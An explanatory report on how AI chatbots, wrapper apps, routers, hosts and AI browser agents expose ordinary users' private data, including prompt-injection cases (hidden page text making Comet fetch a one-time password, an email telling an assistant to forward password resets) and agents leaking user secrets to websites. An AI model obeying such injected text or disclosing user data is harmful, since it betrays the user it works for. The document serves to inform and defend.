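# Safety risks of AI services for non-technical users: private data leaks and flaws in AI browsers

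## How chatbots, AI apps and browser agents reach ordinary users

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Almost every current chatbot uses a large language model, a system that a company has trained on very large amounts of text to produce such answers. The company that develops the model is called the model provider. OpenAI provides the models in ChatGPT, Anthropic provides those in Claude, and Google provides those in Gemini. Most people use a model only through an app, website or browser built around it.

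ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item from December, reports that it had 900 million in February and that just over 100 million people now pay, so the large majority use ChatGPT for free. Facebook took eight and a half years to reach its first billion users and ChatGPT took under four, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. These totals cover ChatGPT as a whole and do not separate out the people who use Atlas, OpenAI's web browser.

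Messages to chatbots can be very private. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) describes an unprotected database belonging to Chat & Ask AI, an app with more than 50 million users, in which a researcher reportedly found discussions of illegal activities and requests for help with suicide. These examples don't show how common such messages are.

These users face two risks. The first is that the wrong person reads their chats on the company computers that store or transmit them. This can happen with even the simplest chatbot, because it only requires that people confide in it. The second risk comes from AI agents, which are AI systems that not only answer users but also take actions for them, such as opening pages, filling in forms or sending messages. An attacker who can influence an agent can make it act against its user.

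### A health question and the companies that can read it

A woman who asks a phone app whether to worry about a lump in her breast may be using a wrapper app, whose maker has no model of its own and passes her messages to another company's. One example is Chat & Ask AI, which lets users choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and shows them the replies.

Her phone sends more than her question. The model doesn't store earlier messages itself, so the app resends the earlier part of the conversation each time. Everything sent to the model in one request, including attached files and those earlier messages, is called the prompt. If she asked for help with her CV earlier in the same chat, the prompt now contains her name, address and employer as well as her question about the lump, and anyone who can read it after it leaves her phone can work out who she is without her account details.

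Encryption protects the text while it travels. OpenAI, for instance, tells business customers that it encrypts their content between them and OpenAI, and again between OpenAI and its service providers. The owner of a café's wifi therefore sees only scrambled data. But each company that receives the text unscrambles it to do its part of the work.

The first company to do so is the app's developer. It can read everything and normally stores the chat, since users expect to find their old conversations when they come back. Chat & Ask AI kept each user's entire chat history, the models used and other settings in Firebase, a Google service that developers use to store their apps' data. Whether the lump question stays private already depends on how well a small software company has set up a database.

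Some wrapper apps send the prompt straight to a model provider. Others use a router, a company that receives requests from apps and forwards each one to one of many companies that run models. The best-known router is OpenRouter. *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026) describes it as a middleman that lets the developer name a model, then picks a company to run it based on price, speed or quality. OpenRouter offers more than 600 models through more than 80 such companies, so a developer needs only one connection instead of dozens.

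The router can also read the prompt. According to its documentation, OpenRouter does not keep prompts or replies by default, though it always records details such as the length of a message and how long the reply took. However, it may keep content that its screening flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and for certain destinations it or the company there may keep any request in order to prevent abuse. The customer, in this case the app's developer, can also switch on logging, or let OpenRouter use its prompts and replies to improve the product in return for a 1% discount. The developer gets the discount, and the woman with the lump does not see that setting.

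The next company involved is the host, which runs the model on its own computers. A model provider can host its own models, as OpenAI does. If a provider has published a model for anyone to download, independent companies such as Together can host it, and the provider may then never see the conversation. The host can always see it, because its computers must hold a question in readable form for the model to answer it.

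Hosts differ in what they keep. Some promise zero data retention, which OpenRouter defines as no routine storage after processing. Others keep prompts for a set period, and some may use them to train future models. By default, OpenAI keeps logs that may contain prompts and replies for up to 30 days to detect abuse, or longer where the law requires it. It does not train on data sent through its developer interface unless the customer agrees. Developers who use OpenRouter can opt to restrict requests to hosts that promise zero retention. The default setting also allows hosts that may store data, as *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) points out.

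A promise not to store data also depends on the company keeping it. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reported break-ins at three hosts and cases in which zero-retention settings had no effect. After that research, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced a check of whether hosts pass requests on to third parties, so requests may reach companies that even OpenRouter is unaware of. If the app lets the model search the web, a search company also receives some version of the question and handles it under its own policy.

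Answering the question about the lump does not change the model, and the question leaves no trace in it unless someone later uses the stored chat for training. The reply travels back through the host, the router and the app. Each of them can read both the question and the reply, and the app saves both. The reply often reveals more than the question because it restates a hesitant, misspelled worry in clear medical terms.

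If she had typed the same words into ChatGPT, one company would have been the app maker, host and model provider. According to Moore's research, as relayed in *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, users expose their data least when they go directly to the company that provides the service. That company can still suffer a break-in or share data under its agreements with others.

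### An invoice and a browser that is already logged in

An AI browser is a web browser with an AI assistant built in or added as an extension. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists Atlas, Comet, Copilot in Edge and Gemini in Chrome as examples. The assistant usually sits in a panel beside the page. It can answer questions and summarise what is on the screen, and in many products it can also take actions for the user.

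The browser agent is the part of an AI browser that reads pages and may click and type as the user. University of Washington researchers, who studied seven of these browsers, give the example of a user asking for a holiday plan. The agent opens tabs to compare routes and restaurants, makes the reservations and puts them in the calendar.

A browser agent can act in a user's accounts because it works inside the user's logged-in session. When someone signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a small file called a cookie. The browser sends the cookie back with every later click, so the user doesn't have to type the password again, and the site treats whatever the browser does as done by the account's owner. This is why anyone who picks up an unlocked laptop with the email open can use the email account. The website generally cannot distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's.

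Take the request "find the invoice in my email and pay it". A browser agent with full permissions would go about it roughly like this:

1. It opens the webmail page, where the user is already signed in, and searches for the invoice. It reads the senders, subject lines and opening words of everything the search finds, including messages from complete strangers.
2. It opens the likeliest message and the attached file, and reads the amount, the due date and the account number.
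3. It goes to the bank's website. If the user is signed in there, or the browser fills in a saved password, the agent can see the balance, recent payments and saved payees.
4. It enters the payment and presses the button to confirm. If the bank sends its security code by email, the agent can read that as well.

The job needed one email and one payment, but the user's signed-in session also lets the agent read years of correspondence, including password-reset messages from other websites, and forward or delete emails. The agent has similarly broad access to every other site where the user is signed in. Some browser agents can also reach beyond web pages. Unit 42 found that Chrome lets its Gemini panel read files on the computer, take screenshots and use the camera and microphone so that it can carry out complex tasks.

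Products differ in how much of this they permit, and the University of Washington team found that browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. An ordinary browser keeps websites from reading each other's content, under a rule called the same-origin policy. An agent that reads in one tab and types in another can carry information between sites despite this rule, much as a person does by copying and pasting.

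Few people seem to let AI handle their money yet. 송 (2026) reports in *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용* that AI accounted for less than 1% of payments on Black Friday. According to the same report, OpenAI plans to widen access to Dots, an always-on assistant, so that share may rise. Even without making payments, an agent can do damage just by reading a user's email.

### Prompt injection and the three conditions for theft

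In the first step of the invoice job, the agent read text that strangers had written. Anyone who knows an email address can send text to that mailbox, including text meant for the agent. Prompt injection is text placed in a page, email or file that an AI system mistakes for an instruction from its user. The programmer and writer Simon Willison coined the term. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of an email telling the user's assistant that the user wants all password-reset messages forwarded to a certain address and then deleted.

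An AI model reading an email has more trouble than a human secretary would in telling who an instruction came from, because the user's request, the product's own rules and the email's contents all reach it as one long sequence of text. Models are useful because they follow instructions in plain language, but nothing in that sequence reliably separates the instructions they should follow from text they were only supposed to read. Developers can reduce the risk by training and instructing a model not to obey such text. They can't eliminate it, because a model may respond differently to the same text on different occasions and an attacker can keep rewording the message.

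Prompt injection is easy to confuse with jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get a model to produce something its maker forbids. Jailbreaking mostly embarrasses the company, but prompt injection harms users who only asked for help with a task such as writing an email.

An attacker can steal data this way only if the AI system has access to private data, is exposed to text that an attacker could have written, and has some way to send information out. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. The invoice job meets all three conditions before the agent reaches the bank, because a mailbox is full of private data, receives text from strangers, and can send email.

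Data can leave by routes much less obvious than a send button. When a browser or chatbot opens a web address or loads an image, the address itself can carry information to whoever runs the website. A plain chatbot can therefore meet the conditions too. Willison (2026) describes how the ordinary Claude chat has memories of a user's past conversations and a tool for reading web pages. That tool can bring in hostile instructions and also carry data away in the addresses it visits. Anthropic had restricted it to addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's own search had returned, but a researcher, Ayush Paul, found a hole in the restriction.

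Such cases are common. Willison's 2025 article lists 14 between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others, and three more from the weeks before he wrote it. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave, though the model remained as easy to fool as before. This is a reasonable fix, because theft needs all three conditions and removing any one stops it. It is much harder to apply to a browser agent, because people want one almost entirely for reading private pages, reading strangers' pages and sending information to websites.

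The three conditions also describe only data theft. A stranger's email could get the agent to change the account number on a payment even if no private data leaks. The agent only needs to be able to read the email and make payments.

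## Why users cannot judge the risks themselves

The woman with the question about the lump and the person with the invoice both have to decide whether a service is safe enough to use, but very little of what they need to know appears on the screen. She would need to know which companies receive her words and how long each keeps a copy. The person with the invoice would also need to know what the browser agent can read and do, and whether any of the emails or pages it opens contain hidden instructions.

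### What appears on the screen

A wrapper app shows its own name and often the name of a model, but users cannot tell from these which router or host also handles their text. Other recipients are even harder to spot. ChatGPT users can open custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that other people have set up for particular jobs, some of which send information to outside services. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) examined 1,568 custom GPTs with such services and found that 738 collect information from the conversation. Chatbot websites may also pass text to companies that measure visitor behavior. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that University of California, Davis researchers examined the network traffic of 20 chatbot services and found three sending readable conversation text to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets a site's owner replay what a visitor did. The researchers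 had to inspect the traffic to discover this because the chat window looks the same whether or not the text is shared.

Some companies do name the recipients. The search company DuckDuckGo runs a wrapper service called Duck.ai, and a help page lists the companies that receive its users' prompts. The page states that they have all agreed to delete prompts and replies as soon as they have generated an answer. A user who finds that page still has to take the promise on trust. One participant in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) wanted independent checks that companies really delete conversations as promised. Deleting a chat removes it from the user's own list, but nothing on the screen shows whether a router or host still has a copy.

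A browser agent usually appears as a panel with a text box, whatever it can do. *SPILLage* (2026) compared Atlas, Comet and the assistant in the Brave browser on ten shopping requests that included many personal details about the user. Atlas and Brave used only the details relevant to the purchase. In several cases, Comet pasted large parts of the conversation into the search boxes of outside websites, including the user's trauma history, medication and employer. A shopper could not have predicted this difference by looking at the three panels. Ten requests are too few to rank the products, and any of them may have changed since.

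Hidden instructions are the hardest thing to check, because the agent reads text that the user can't see. An attacker can write the instructions in white on a white background, or put them in a part of the page's code that browsers don't display. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) recounts how Brave's security team used such text against Comet. Asking for a summary of the page was enough to make Comet follow the hidden instructions, and in one case it fetched a one-time password from the user's email. Technical knowledge doesn't help much. David Kohlbrenner, one of the University of Washington researchers, advises even "relatively savvy" users not to trust these agents in a browser that holds their logins.

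### What developers publish about their agents

A determined user could read what the developer has published. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) systematically reviews this material for 30 prominent agents, chosen from 95 candidates because they can act with little supervision, are open to the public and need no programming skill. Twelve are chat applications, thirteen are business tools, and five operate a browser or a whole device.

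The researchers tried to fill in 45 fields for each agent, including what it can do, when it asks for approval and how its developer has tested it. They used documentation, websites, demos and papers available by the end of 2025, and did not test the agents themselves. A second researcher reviewed every entry. The developers then had four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

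For 25 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests. For 23 they found no information about outside testing, and they could document such testing for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Only four agents had a safety report of their own rather than one about the underlying model. The difference matters because a model that is harmless in a chat window can do damage once it has tools, a memory and access to someone's email. Developers disclosed more about performance, publishing scores for how well nine of the agents carry out tasks.

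Perplexity's Comet was one of three agents the researchers examined in more detail. They placed it at the top of their autonomy scale because it works on its own after the user sends a request and offers no easy way to step in before it finishes. They found no safety evaluation of Comet as an agent, no outside testing, and no description of how Perplexity limits the damage if something goes wrong, apart from defences against prompt injection. Perplexity had published research on those defences, but no results showing how well they protect Comet. Security researchers had reported several ways to attack Comet during 2025.

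An empty field means only that Staufer and colleagues found nothing public. Perplexity may have run tests without publishing the results, and developers may have published more since the end of 2025. Comet could even be safer than an agent with more documentation, but unpublished test results cannot help someone decide whether to install it.

### What users believe about their chats

Companies explain some of what they do with chats in their privacy policies, but few people read them. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 211 British chatbot users, and 24% said they had read the policy or terms of the chatbot they used. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) asked 267 Americans how far they agreed that they review such policies, and the average answer was 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Its participants, recruited through social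 media and friends, were young and highly educated, so the wider public may differ. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who use chatbots to support their mental health, and 13 of them never read the policies. One complained that the policies run to about 18 pages and suspected that companies make them long on purpose.

In *Chat First, Worry Later*, Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026) gave 224 Europeans who use ChatGPT at work eleven true-or-false statements based on OpenAI's policies. The average participant got 36% right, below the 50% expected from random guessing, partly because "unsure" counted as a wrong answer. The most common mistake, made by 90% of participants, was to think the policy guaranteed that OpenAI would anonymise their personal information, when it only mentioned the possibility. The answers date from around the start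 of 2024, so some of the details will have changed. A third of the participants worked in IT and technology, so the low scores are hard to attribute to a lack of technical background.

Many users also don't know that companies may use their chats to train models. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened a representative sample of 3,270 British adults in mid-2024 and questioned 906 who used chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 54% did not know that their data could be used to improve a model, and another 10% believed it wasn't. Only 14% knew that they could opt out. Two years later, DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults found that 53% didn't know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. DuckDuckGo has a commercial reason to publicise such worries, since it promotes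 Duck.ai as the private alternative. Its sample also included people who don't use AI at all. Still, the two results are close and give no sign that awareness improved over those two years.

Awareness was much higher in a survey by Malki and colleagues, where 76% of participants had heard of chats being used for training. The researchers had first explained what training a model means, which may have helped people recognise the idea, and 71% of the sample had a degree. Even in this group, only 7% had opted out, and most of those who knew about the option had not used it.

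The same participants often misunderstood what the privacy settings do. Malki and colleagues showed them a made-up settings page and asked what would happen if they opted out of training. Opting out stops the company from using their chats for future training, but doesn't remove what the model has already learned from them. Just over half chose this answer, while 36% thought the model would also lose what it had learned. Nearly all expected that if they deleted a chat history or an account, the company would permanently delete their data within a few days, and almost half expected the model to lose what it had learned from that data in that time too. People who believe this may share more because they think they can take it back.

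People also seem to underestimate how many others may see their chats. About 40% of the participants had heard that a chatbot company's staff might read users' conversations, although 91% thought it possible once the researchers suggested it. Only a quarter had heard of browser extensions that secretly copy prompts. In the American survey, 25% knew that courts or the police can demand chat records. Seven of the 21 people in the mental-health interviews assumed that HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy, covered what they told a chatbot. HIPAA applies to certain healthcare providers and their business partners, and most chatbot companies are neither.

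There is much less evidence on what people believe about agents. In interviews for *PrivWeb* (2025), users of agents that operate a screen were unsure what data these collect, and worried that the agents would gather too much or make clumsy mistakes. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study of chatbots that people add to group chats, in which many participants underestimated what the bots could read, including deleted messages. None of the surveys above covered whether people had heard of prompt injection, in which text on a web page acts as instructions to their browser.

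By 2024, some users had already created the conditions for such an attack. Grosse and Ebert found that 16% of people who used chatbots in their leisure time had connected one to another program, and 6% had connected one to their email. About 8% had both connected a program and given the chatbot material someone else had written. This doesn't mean anyone attacked them, and the survey came before products such as Atlas and Comet, which combine connected programs and other people's material in a single window.

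### Why experience teaches so little

People can find out that a chatbot gives silly answers by using it, but they can't find out this way that it leaks their data. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about a lump in March, and in November she gets a scam call from someone who knows about it. She can't tell whether the leak came from one of the companies that handled her question, or from her clinic, her insurer or another app where she asked the same thing. More likely, nobody calls and she never learns that a stranger has read her messages, so her experience with the app is the same as if they had stayed private.

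A browser agent can leak information while doing its job well. Comet pasted someone's medical history into a shop's search box while giving the user the shopping help they had asked for. An attack can also take effect long after the user has left the page that caused it. The University of Washington team points out that many agents store notes from earlier tasks and may lose track of which website a note came from. An instruction that the agent ignored when it first read it could therefore influence a later visit, when the user has no reason to think of the original page.

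Watching the agent closely may not solve this. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) recorded where 36 people looked and what they checked while doing programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes made mistakes that were easy to miss. Participants often felt highly confident while missing the less obvious mistakes. They made general checks that could not have exposed the problem, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. The study was about faulty code, so it doesn't show how often people would miss a theft. Unlike an ordinary mistake, however, a theft may be hidden deliberately, because an attacker has a reason to keep the visible result looking normal.

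### Sharing less and choosing known brands

Users can protect themselves to some extent without knowing any of this, by keeping private information out of chatbots and sticking to companies they have heard of. Nobody can leak what a user never typed. Many people already follow some of this advice. About half of Grosse and Ebert's participants said they either kept sensitive information out of their chats or always edited it first, and more than nine in ten said they had never given a chatbot a password, passport number or bank details at work. These are self-reports, and people may not notice everything they reveal.

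Users can easily leave out bank details because a chatbot rarely needs them, but it is much harder to leave out a lump when that is what they are asking about. About half of the people in the mental-health interviews had turned to chatbots because professional help was too expensive or otherwise out of reach. For them, following advice to share less would mean going without help. In the DuckDuckGo survey, 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from people such as a close friend, parent or doctor.

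As a compromise, users can describe a problem but leave out anything that identifies them. Ten of the 21 interviewees took precautions like this or technical ones. One asked the chatbot to tell a story about a 65-year-old woman in a book, then discussed her own troubles as if they were the character's. This should make a leaked chat less harmful if her account and earlier messages don't reveal her name. But it takes constant attention, and a chatbot can be designed to make users less careful. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports an experiment with 502 people on chatbots built to draw out personal details.

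Choosing a known brand also has advantages. It can mean that fewer companies handle the text, and Staufer and colleagues found that the largest AI companies published the most about safety. But a known brand doesn't protect users from every risk. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) reports that in July 2026 people found Claude conversations in Google's search results because users had created public links to them.

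Brand is an even poorer guide to the risks of AI browsers. Atlas did well in the shopping comparison, but the University of Washington team successfully attacked it in a test. The team also found the conditions for similar attacks in Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome and Comet, so the list includes products from three of the best-known AI companies. Firefox AI Mode, the least risky browser the team tested, could also do the least, so what the agent could do would have been a better guide for users than who made it.

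Users also cannot rely on telling the agent to keep their information private. *AgentTell* (2026) tested this with six models and 20 scenarios. The agents held a secret about the user and had to choose between options on a website. One option matched the secret, while another was general and would have completed the task without revealing anything. If the user is diabetic, for example, the agent might pick a diabetic meal on a form where "standard" would do, and the website's owner could infer the diagnosis even though the agent never wrote it down. Every session included an instruction to protect the user's privacy, but the agents still picked the revealing option in 61% of 7,630 sessions. They picked that same option in only about 1% of sessions when they held a different secret, so the secret was clearly driving the choice.

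Training users has had mixed results against phishing, the most similar threat with a long history. Phishing emails impersonate a trusted sender to get a password or a payment. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a study in which Lain and colleagues followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months. Employees who fell for a test email were sent to a page of voluntary training, which was ineffective and in some cases made people more likely to fall for another. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists a 2017 experiment with a better result, in which mindfulness training made people less susceptible than either a set of rules or no training.

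Even good phishing training would not transfer well to browser agents. It teaches people to examine messages they can see, whereas prompt injection can use text that only the agent reads. Privacy training transfers better, but the effect may be small. In the quiz by Nirschl and colleagues, people whose employers had rules about AI knew a little more but still got fewer than 40% of the statements right. Knowledge also doesn't always change behaviour. In the study of group-chat bots, even well-informed users typically kept using the bots because they were useful.

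Warnings seem to work better when they appear just as someone is about to send a message. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) built a copy of ChatGPT and gave ten computer science students everyday tasks such as drafting emails and summarising documents. The materials contained personal details, but the students weren't told that the study was about privacy. In the first session, they concentrated on the task and showed little concern for those details. In the second, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send a name, address, phone number or similar item, and let them remove it, replace it with a fake or make it less specific. The students then protected many more of the personal details, sometimes by editing the text themselves.

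The study had only ten students, and all of them used the version with the panel second, so practice could explain some of the change. The panel also recognised only certain kinds of detail, and by design it ignored health and financial information, so it would have missed the lump. Its most useful feature may have been its simplest, which was to put ChatGPT's setting for opting out of training in plain view. Students became more aware of the setting and used it more.

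## Chats exposed by an app's own unprotected databases

When the woman with the lump opens her app a week later, her old chat is still there because the developer has stored a copy. In some of the largest reported exposures of private chats, developers had left copies like this one where strangers could fetch them over the internet without breaking in.

### How a phone app stores a chat

Many app developers rent a database from a cloud service such as Google's Firebase. In an older design, the app connects to the developer's server, and only that server connects to the database. Firebase lets the app connect to the database directly, so the developer puts the database's address and a key that identifies the project into the app. Anyone who downloads the app can unpack it and read both.

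That isn't a mistake in itself. *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* (Antipov, 2026) makes this point about Supabase, a similar service that provides public keys meant for apps and web pages. The public key only identifies which project a request is for. Separate access rules, written by the developer, determine who can read what.

When the woman sends her question, the app saves it in a record with the time and her account ID. When the app later requests her old chats, it includes proof of that ID. The database checks the request against the rules before returning any data. A sound rule compares the two IDs and releases a record only to the person who wrote it. Google Cloud's *Fix insecure rules* recommends rules of this kind and warns developers against letting everyone, or every signed-in user, read the data.

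A database rule that only requires people to sign in doesn't keep chats private, because a consumer app gives an account to anyone who asks for one. A stranger can register, bypass the app and request everybody's chats directly from the database, and the rule will allow it. This is like a hotel where every guest's card opens every room. The fault isn't visible in the app itself, because the app only requests the chats of the person using it.

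The maker of Bondu, an AI toy, made a similar mistake with a website that held children's conversations. According to OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026), anyone with a Gmail account could read more than 50,000 chat logs until the company fixed the flaw.

Google Cloud's guide explains that a new database created in Firebase's control panel blocks all access by default, so the developer has to loosen the rules to get the app working and should then tighten them before release. That last step is easy to forget because the app appears to work even when its rules are too loose, whereas a developer notices an overly strict rule at once because it breaks the app.

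### The Chat & Ask AI exposure

Chat & Ask AI belongs to Codeway, a Turkish company that says it has more than 300 employees. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* first reported that a security researcher who goes by Harry had found that anyone could become a signed-in user and reach the app's stored data. He said he could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, and he copied a sample of one million messages from 60,000 users to analyse. The files also showed when each chat took place and what the user had named the chatbot.

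Harry reported the fault to Codeway on 20 January 2026 and says the company fixed it in all its apps within hours. Maiberg (2026) reports in *Millions of peoples' privacy rights reportedly compromised in AI apps data breach* that the fault had also exposed users of Codeway's other popular apps. At the time, the app's website promised "enterprise-grade security". Codeway did not respond to Maiberg's request for comment, so the public figures rest mainly on Harry's account and emails 404 Media saw.

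It is unclear how long the database was open. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* suggests it may have been a long time and notes that it is hard to tell whether anyone else copied the data. Hackread also describes the database's rules as fully public, with no password needed, whereas 404 Media describes a sign-in that anyone could obtain, but in either case a determined stranger could have read the chats.

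The difference does affect which warnings a developer sees. In *1.4 Billion user records exposed by insecure Firebase instances*, the pseudonymous researcher MrBruh found that Firebase's control panel displayed a warning if the rules let in everyone, but not if they let in any signed-in user. He reported this to Google, which replied on 22 January 2026, two days after Harry contacted Codeway. Google said that it emailed developers weekly about both kinds of rule and was considering a control panel warning for the second. It also argued that some apps have good reasons to leave data open and that it can't tell which ones do. It closed the report as "Won't Fix". If the emails went out as described, Codeway may have had warnings before Harry got in touch.

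CovertLabs, a security research group, published different figures for the same app in Firehound, its public registry of leaking apps. AppleInsider reports that the registry listed more than 406 million exposed files and records, and that the researcher behind it counted 380 million messages from over 18 million users. Malwarebytes says that Harry set up the registry, so the two sets of figures seem to come from the same researcher and don't independently confirm each other.

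The gap is partly because the 406 million includes files and records that aren't messages. But the CovertLabs count still has 80 million more messages than the one Harry gave 404 Media, and at least several million fewer users. He may have counted at different times, or included people with an account but no saved chats in only one count. None of the published reports explains this difference. A cautious estimate is that the database exposed at least 18 million people and 300 million messages.

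### How common open databases are

heise online's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps* reports that CovertLabs' registry listed 198 iPhone apps and that data was accessible in 196 of them. According to 9to5Mac's *Firehound is a huge repository of App Store apps exposing data*, the registry lists apps that the project had already identified as leaking, so the 99% rate doesn't apply to AI apps in general.

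The project also did not choose its apps at random. According to the scanning tool's PyPI download page, *Firebase security scanner for iOS apps*, the user either searches the App Store for a term or supplies a list of apps, and the tool then downloads each app and tests its Firebase setup. heise online found the selection criteria unclear but noted an apparent focus on AI apps.

According to Malwarebytes, the same researcher reportedly found the Firebase fault in 103 of 200 iPhone apps he scanned. This figure is more useful because it includes apps that passed the scan. However, if he chose kinds of app he already suspected, half is still too high an estimate for apps in general.

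Much larger scans found much lower rates. MrBruh and his friends examined the 1.5 million most popular Android apps, of which 800,000 contained usable Firebase settings. In 11,126 of these, about 1.4%, a stranger could reach user records. They counted 1.43 billion exposed records without reading any of them. The rate among apps that store data in Firebase must be higher, because many of the 800,000 used Firebase only to measure how people use the apps, and the scan checked only one collection of records with a common name. An older study by the security company Appthority looked only at apps that connected to a Firebase database. It found about one in ten unsecured, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *Firebase App Vulnerability Exposes Millions of Users' Data*.

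Neither of those scans focused on AI. The news site Cybernews examined 38,630 Android apps that advertise AI features. TechRadar's *Shock report claims Android apps have leaked over 730TB of user data* reports that Cybernews found 285 Firebase databases with no access control. That is fewer than one per hundred apps, but a search for databases with no access control would miss those that admit anyone who signs in, as Chat & Ask AI's did.

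Even a rate of 1% affects many people, because some of the faulty apps are very popular. Five of those in MrBruh's scan had 100 million downloads each. Few developers reacted as quickly as Codeway. MrBruh sent nearly 9,900 warning emails, and about 8,300 arrived. A month later, developers had fixed 228 databases, but about 1.34 billion of the 1.43 billion records were still open.

### Open storage, open streams and keys inside the app

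Apps can also expose chats through a storage bucket, which is a folder on a cloud company's computers with its own access settings. Apps usually keep large files there, such as photos and exported conversations. In October 2026, Cybernews reported that 302.ai, an intermediary that gives customers access to models from several providers, had left such a bucket open to the public. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) describes 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs. The logs contained prompts and replies, and some included home addresses and dates of birth.

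The bucket also held customer-support chats from a well-known maker of sex dolls, which had used 302.ai to run its chatbot. The doll maker's customers had probably never heard of 302.ai. After Cybernews contacted 302.ai, the service took the files offline, and Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had downloaded them. The fault was in 302.ai's own storage and doesn't imply a breach at any of the model providers it connects to.

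Chats can also leak while they move between parts of a service. The developer of the AI companion apps Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat put no password on Kafka, a program the apps used to pass messages between computers in real time, so anyone who found its address could watch conversations as they happened. Cybernews discovered the leak on 28 August 2025, according to Teiss' *AI girlfriend apps expose millions of private chats and images*. The stream stayed open until mid-September, according to heise online's *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone*.

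BetaNews' *AI girlfriend apps leaked millions of intimate conversations and images* reports that the apps leaked more than 43 million messages and 600,000 images and videos from over 400,000 users. Almost all of the content was sexual. The leak contained no names or email addresses, but it did contain internet addresses and device identifiers, which someone could match against other leaks to identify the users. It also contained login tokens that could have let a stranger take over accounts.

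A third kind of exposure happens when developers leave secret keys inside an app. Unlike the public key described earlier, a secret key works like a password for the developer's own accounts and should never leave the developer's servers. In March 2026, Oversecured, a company that tests mobile apps, examined 17 AI companion and chatbot apps for Android. Oversecured's *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026) describes one app that shipped with both an OpenAI key and a private key to the developer's Google Cloud account. Anyone who unpacked the app could copy both keys.

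The Google key opened the developer's billing system. Oversecured argues that it could also have opened users' conversations if the developer kept them in the same project, but doesn't report that the developer did. The 17 apps together had more than 150 million installs. Biometric Update's *Aura breach and AI companion app flaws sharpen privacy fears* reports that ten of them had a flaw that could expose users' chat histories. Some of these flaws could expose chats in other ways, such as by letting a malicious advert query the conversations stored on the phone. Oversecured didn't name the apps because the developers had not yet fixed them.

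Keys left inside apps are very common, but most don't give access to anyone's chats. Cybernews found at least one "secret" in 72% of the AI apps it examined. More than 81% of the secrets were Google Cloud details such as project names, and many were probably public information that an app needs to work. Keys to AI models were rare, and a thief could normally use them to send new requests at the developer's expense but not to read old conversations.

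PointGuard AI's *Hardcoded Android Keys Opened Gemini to Anyone on the Wire* summarises research by the security company CloudSEK on 22 popular Android apps. Their developers had included Google keys that were harmless at the time. When a developer later switched on Gemini for the same project, the old keys gave access to it too. In the language app ELSA Speak, the researchers could reach audio files that users had uploaded. Releasing a new version without the key doesn't solve the problem, because the old key keeps working until the developer cancels it. The University of Vienna describes a study of 10,331 Android and iPhone apps, which found that developers often forgot to cancel old keys.

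### Why wrapper apps are prone to this

A wrapper app's developer can pay to use an excellent model, but still has to handle accounts, stored chats and access rules. Every flaw Oversecured found in its audit was in the part of the service built by the app's developer.

Some of these developers are very small. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) interviewed one who had launched a companion chatbot service alone and soon had nearly 400 users, about 5,000 messages and roughly $100 a month in revenue. A business that small can't afford a security team. But size is only part of the explanation, because Codeway had hundreds of employees and still got its database rules wrong.

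AI has also made it possible to publish an app without understanding databases. Antipov reports that the security company UpGuard checked about 300,000 web domains that appeared to use Supabase and found 16,326 readable databases, some of them in projects built with AI assistants. More than half seemed to contain personal information, although UpGuard mostly judged this from the names of tables and fields. An AI coding assistant can produce a working app without limiting who can read its database tables, and the user may not know that access still needs to be restricted.

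In Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), researchers said that certain app-building tools made everything public unless the user changed a setting. Another such tool, Lovable, builds websites from plain-language descriptions. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, records a flaw that let strangers read or change the databases of sites Lovable had generated. Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer is responsible for protecting their own app's data. But many of those customers chose such a tool because they can't program, so they would struggle to check the database rules.

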